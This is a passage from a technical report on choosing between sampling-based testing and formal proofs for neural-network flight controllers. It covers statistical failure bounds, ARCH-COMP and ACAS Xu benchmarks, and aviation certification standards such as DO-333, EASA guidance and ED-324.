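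Tools that attempt real proofs also benefited from this gap. On the 2025 soundness benchmark, where every "holds" is wrong, NeuralSAT earned points for 12 "holds" answers and CORA for 18. The alternative scoring penalised all 30. Kaulen and colleagues say that future competitions may use the known answers for such benchmarks. In the longer term, they want tools to supply a proof with every "holds", which a sampling method could not do.

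## When sampling remains the practical choice

A set-based proof requires the network's weights, equations for the machine and a safety property written as a set. Sampling requires only a system the assessor can run, a rule for recognising a failure and, for any claim about probability, a distribution to draw from. An assessor who lacks any of the requirements for a proof, or who wants to know a failure rate, will usually have to sample. The best kind of sampling depends on the time and other resources each run takes, the number of variables and the intended claim.

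### No equations or weights

A supplier may deliver a controller only as a compiled program, and a simulator may contain thousands of lines of code that nobody has written as equations. ARCH-COMP has a separate category for such systems, where tools analyse executable models and must find inputs that violate a requirement (Khandait, *ARCH-COMP 2026*). The search for collisions in the ACAS Xa prototypes was of the same kind because the search program controlled only the simulator's random seeds.

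Sometimes the equations are known, but verification tools can't handle their form. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that these tools often cannot encode the formulas that turn two aircraft positions into a distance and an angle. They had to replace the formulas with differential equations, which gave the model nine state variables. Sampling doesn't require this step because a simulator can evaluate the formulas directly.

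If runs are quick and each one returns a score, such as the closest approach, a rare-failure search is the best way to find a failure. If each run returns only a pass or a fail, plain Monte Carlo sampling is the simplest option.

### Systems too large to prove

In 2026, no tool could verify the spacecraft docking benchmark for its full starting set, although the simulated runs looked stable. If 3,000 random starts all stay within the speed limit, an assessor can still make the weaker claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of the starting set leads to a violation.

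Random starts rarely land where the margin is smallest, however. The docking spacecraft is closest to its speed limit at four of the 16 corners of the starting set. If failures occurred only in small boxes at these four corners, each covering 5% of each of the four variables' ranges, one random start in 40,000 would land in a box. Testing every corner takes 16 runs, which form a two-level factorial design and are a sensible addition to the random ones.

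### Rates and random behaviour

Verification can prove that a collision rate is zero, but it can't measure a rate above zero unless the network is small enough for a tool to list all its linear pieces. Plain Monte Carlo simulation can measure rates down to about one in a million if runs take milliseconds. For lower rates, splitting or importance sampling takes far fewer runs.

A comparison of two versions of a system should use the same encounters for both. Suppose each version has about 1,450 collisions in 10 million encounters. If the two sets of encounters are independent, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 54 collisions. If both versions fly the same encounters and 1,300 of the collisions happen with both, only the other 150 for each version affect the difference, and the typical chance difference falls to about 17. Independent encounters would need about ten times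 as many runs to reach the same precision.

Some behaviour is random, such as a pilot's response. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, a pilot who receives a new order to climb or descend can usually choose among three accelerations. One of the four starting climb rates is safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but leads to a collision if the pilot always picks the worst. Over ten one-second steps, the pilot can make up to 59,049 different sequences of choices. A set-based tool can show that at least one sequence ends in a collision, but an airline would also want to know how often real pilots produce such a sequence. Estimating that frequency takes a statistical model of pilots and plain Monte Carlo simulation, whose error doesn't depend on the number of random choices in each run.

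Sensor noise also adds randomness. ACAS X uses a filter to turn noisy measurements into a probability distribution over the intruder's position and velocity, and its tables take that distribution as input. By contrast, the networks that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified receive a single exact state.

### Properties that nobody can write as a set

Flying in fog or snow is one of the main reasons to use machine learning in aircraft. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve. But nobody can specify which pixel values make up "a runway in fog", so there is no input set over which to verify the network.

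A tester can still collect photographs taken in fog. If the network handles 300 randomly chosen ones correctly, its error rate in fog is at most 1% at 95% confidence. Four conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog, darkness, snow and a wet runway, give 16 combinations, and making the same claim for every combination takes 4,800 photographs in total. A covering array can reduce the number of combinations tested, but the tester can then make no such claim about the ones it omits. The photographs must also be independent. Three hundred frames from a single landing show the same runway in the same fog, so they provide little more evidence than one.

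### Debugging and hardware checks

During development, engineers retrain a network often, and each retraining voids earlier proofs. Failures are also common at this stage, and if 1% of runs fail, 300 random runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one. When each run takes hours, a Latin hypercube is a better first choice because it covers the range of every variable evenly and is certain to expose a fault that occurs whenever one variable falls within a wide enough interval.

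Checking the model itself requires runs on the physical machine. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum benchmark, a modelling assumption changed the result. Three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into the required range within half a second if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates and found a starting point from which the pendulum arrives too late. The network is the same in both analyses, so the correct verdict for a real pendulum depends on how its hardware runs the controller.

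Physical runs are expensive, so a designed experiment is the natural choice. An engineer could run the machine at the eight corners of a three-factor design and simulate the same eight settings. The differences between measurement and simulation scatter around zero if the model is accurate, but grow with speed if, for example, the model gets worse at high speed. By the formula for a two-level design, eight runs have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a trend about twice the standard deviation of repeated runs.

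### Choosing a method

| Situation | Cost per run | Variables | Claim wanted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program, no equations | low | many | an example of a failure | rare-failure search |
| System too large to prove | low to moderate | any number | an upper limit on the failure probability | plain Monte Carlo, plus tests at the corners |
| Collision rate above about one in a million | low | any number | a rate, or a difference between two rates | plain Monte Carlo, with shared encounters for comparisons |
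| Lower collision rate | low | any number | a rate | splitting or importance sampling |
| Random pilots or sensors | low | one or more per time step | a rate | plain Monte Carlo |
| Images in fog or snow | high | thousands of pixels, a few named conditions | an error rate for each condition | random images within each condition |
| Early debugging, quick runs | low | any number | any failure | random runs or a gradient attack |
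| Early debugging, slow runs | high | up to about 20 | a first look at the whole range | Latin hypercube |
| Model against hardware | very high | three to six | the size and cause of the mismatch | designed experiment |

### Search first, then prove

Sampling is also useful when a proof is possible. On most ARCH-COMP benchmarks, CORA first simulates random runs. If a run violates the property, CORA repeats it with sets, because a simulator solves the equations of motion only approximately and the violation could be a numerical error. CORA attempts a proof only if no run fails.

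Other tools also look for violations from individual points. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, includes a falsifier that refuted five VerticalCAS cases by random simulation, in 0.03 to 0.2 seconds each. JuliaReach picks one starting point and computes a narrow set around its trajectory. It found violations in both the airplane and double-pendulum benchmarks by starting every uncertain variable at its highest value. PEREGRiNN, an earlier verifier for single networks (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020), draws points uniformly from the input set to catch unsafe networks early.

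Searching for a counterexample before attempting a proof makes sense because the search is quick, and a tool that starts with the proof may spend its whole time limit on a false property, which no sound method can prove. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to refute the property of one double-pendulum controller and 14 minutes to prove a different property of another. If these times were typical, searching first would save time on average if it found a counterexample for more than about one property in 2,000.

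If a search finds no counterexample and the proof attempt then ends in "unknown", the assessor still has the 3/n bound, provided the runs were independent draws from the operating distribution.

### Sampling what the proof leaves open

A proof attempt often settles only part of the starting set. Branch and bound, for example, may have proved most of its boxes safe when time runs out. The assessor can keep those proofs and sample only from the remaining boxes.

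Suppose the proved boxes contain 99% of the operating distribution. The overall failure probability is then

p = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × p_open

where p_open is the failure probability for situations in the open boxes. If 30,000 runs from the open boxes all pass, p_open is at most one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, so p is at most one in a million. Without the proof, the same claim takes 3 million clean runs. In general, if the open boxes contain a share w of the distribution, the bound after n clean runs is 3w/n.

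For a limit of one in a billion, the number of runs falls from 3 billion to 30 million. At a millisecond of network time per encounter, the runs take about 8 hours on one processor instead of about a month.

The assessor has to know the share w for the actual operating distribution. If traffic changes so that 5% of encounters fall in the open boxes, the bound rises to 5 in a million. The share is usually estimated from data, so it has a margin of error. Suppose 10,000 of a million recorded encounters fall in the open boxes. To keep 95% confidence in the combined claim, the assessor can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the limit on w and 2.5% in the limit on the failure rate inside the boxes. The upper limit on w is then 1.02%, and the claim of one in a million takes about 37,600 runs without a failure instead of 30,000.

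The runs must follow the operating distribution within the open boxes. The simplest way to do this is to draw encounters from the whole distribution and discard those that fall in a proved box. Getting 30,000 runs this way takes about 3 million draws, but checking whether an encounter lies in a box takes almost no time compared with simulating it.

The zero in the formula requires a proof. A probabilistic guarantee that each box is at least 99.5% safe would replace the zero with 0.005, and the bound on p would be about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the target.

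The proof must also apply to the system that flies. Suppose pilots respond later than the model assumes, so the real system fails once in 100,000 encounters in the proved region. The overall failure probability is then about 10 in a million, but the 30,000 runs can't reveal this because they all start outside that region. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 there would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out one in a million would take about 3 million, the number the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. A few thousand runs in the proved region are still worthwhile, preferably on the real software, because a single failure would show that the proof doesn't apply.

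Existing ACAS Xu proofs would do little to reduce the number of runs. The ten encounters that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified have zero probability under a continuous distribution. If all ownship speeds were equally likely, Bak and Tran's proof for fast ownships would reduce w to 82% and the number of runs from 3 million to about 2.5 million. In real traffic, it would eliminate almost no runs because few unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

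### What the standards accept

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, requires developers to test every requirement and, for critical software, to show that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. The second demand is easy to meet for a neural network and reveals little, because the code that runs the network is a short sequence of multiplications and additions that a few inputs can fully exercise.

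DO-333, a 2011 supplement from the US standards body RTCA, lets developers use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption in the analysis. Tests on the flight computer remain necessary. A sampling tool that reports that a property holds would not qualify as a formal method under these conditions. Even a sound proof about a network's real-number formula would need a further argument that it applies to the compiled program.

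The standard was not written with learned software in mind, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out separate objectives for machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper (2024). Developers have to show that a trained network is stable throughout the conditions in which it may operate, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't upset its output. They also have to test its robustness in adverse conditions, including snow and fog for camera systems. EASA considers formal methods a promising way to show robustness but "limited to local evaluations" at present. In practice, this leaves tests as the main evidence for the whole operating range, with proofs for small regions inside it.

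EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform in operation than in development. One classical bound for a network trained on n examples is

gap < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a function this type of network can fit. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 parameters, which serves as a rough value for d. For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.001, the formula then requires about 1.6 billion training examples, but the entire ACAS Xu table has 120 million points. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for neural networks and suggests using a large independent test set in the meantime. By a standard inequality for averages, about 35,000 test examples would support the same claim for a network of any size.

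The evidence that a developer has to renew depends on what changes:

- If the system moves to a different computer, EASA lets the developer keep the evidence about the trained network but expects new checks of its implementation.
- If the system moves to another airport, the developer has to collect data on the new conditions and verify the trained network again.

In a 2023 project, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. They concluded that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, but that the tools need further development to handle networks with many inputs.

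EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a human present. The agency took comments on it until August. It has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is now moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

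Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, but it doesn't set a level of robustness that a network must reach.

The aviation industry's standard for machine learning is not finished. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE will call it ARP6983, and EUROCAE will call it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

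According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only models that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze. The ACAS Xu networks fit that description, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning, like the one in the docking benchmark, would not. The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.
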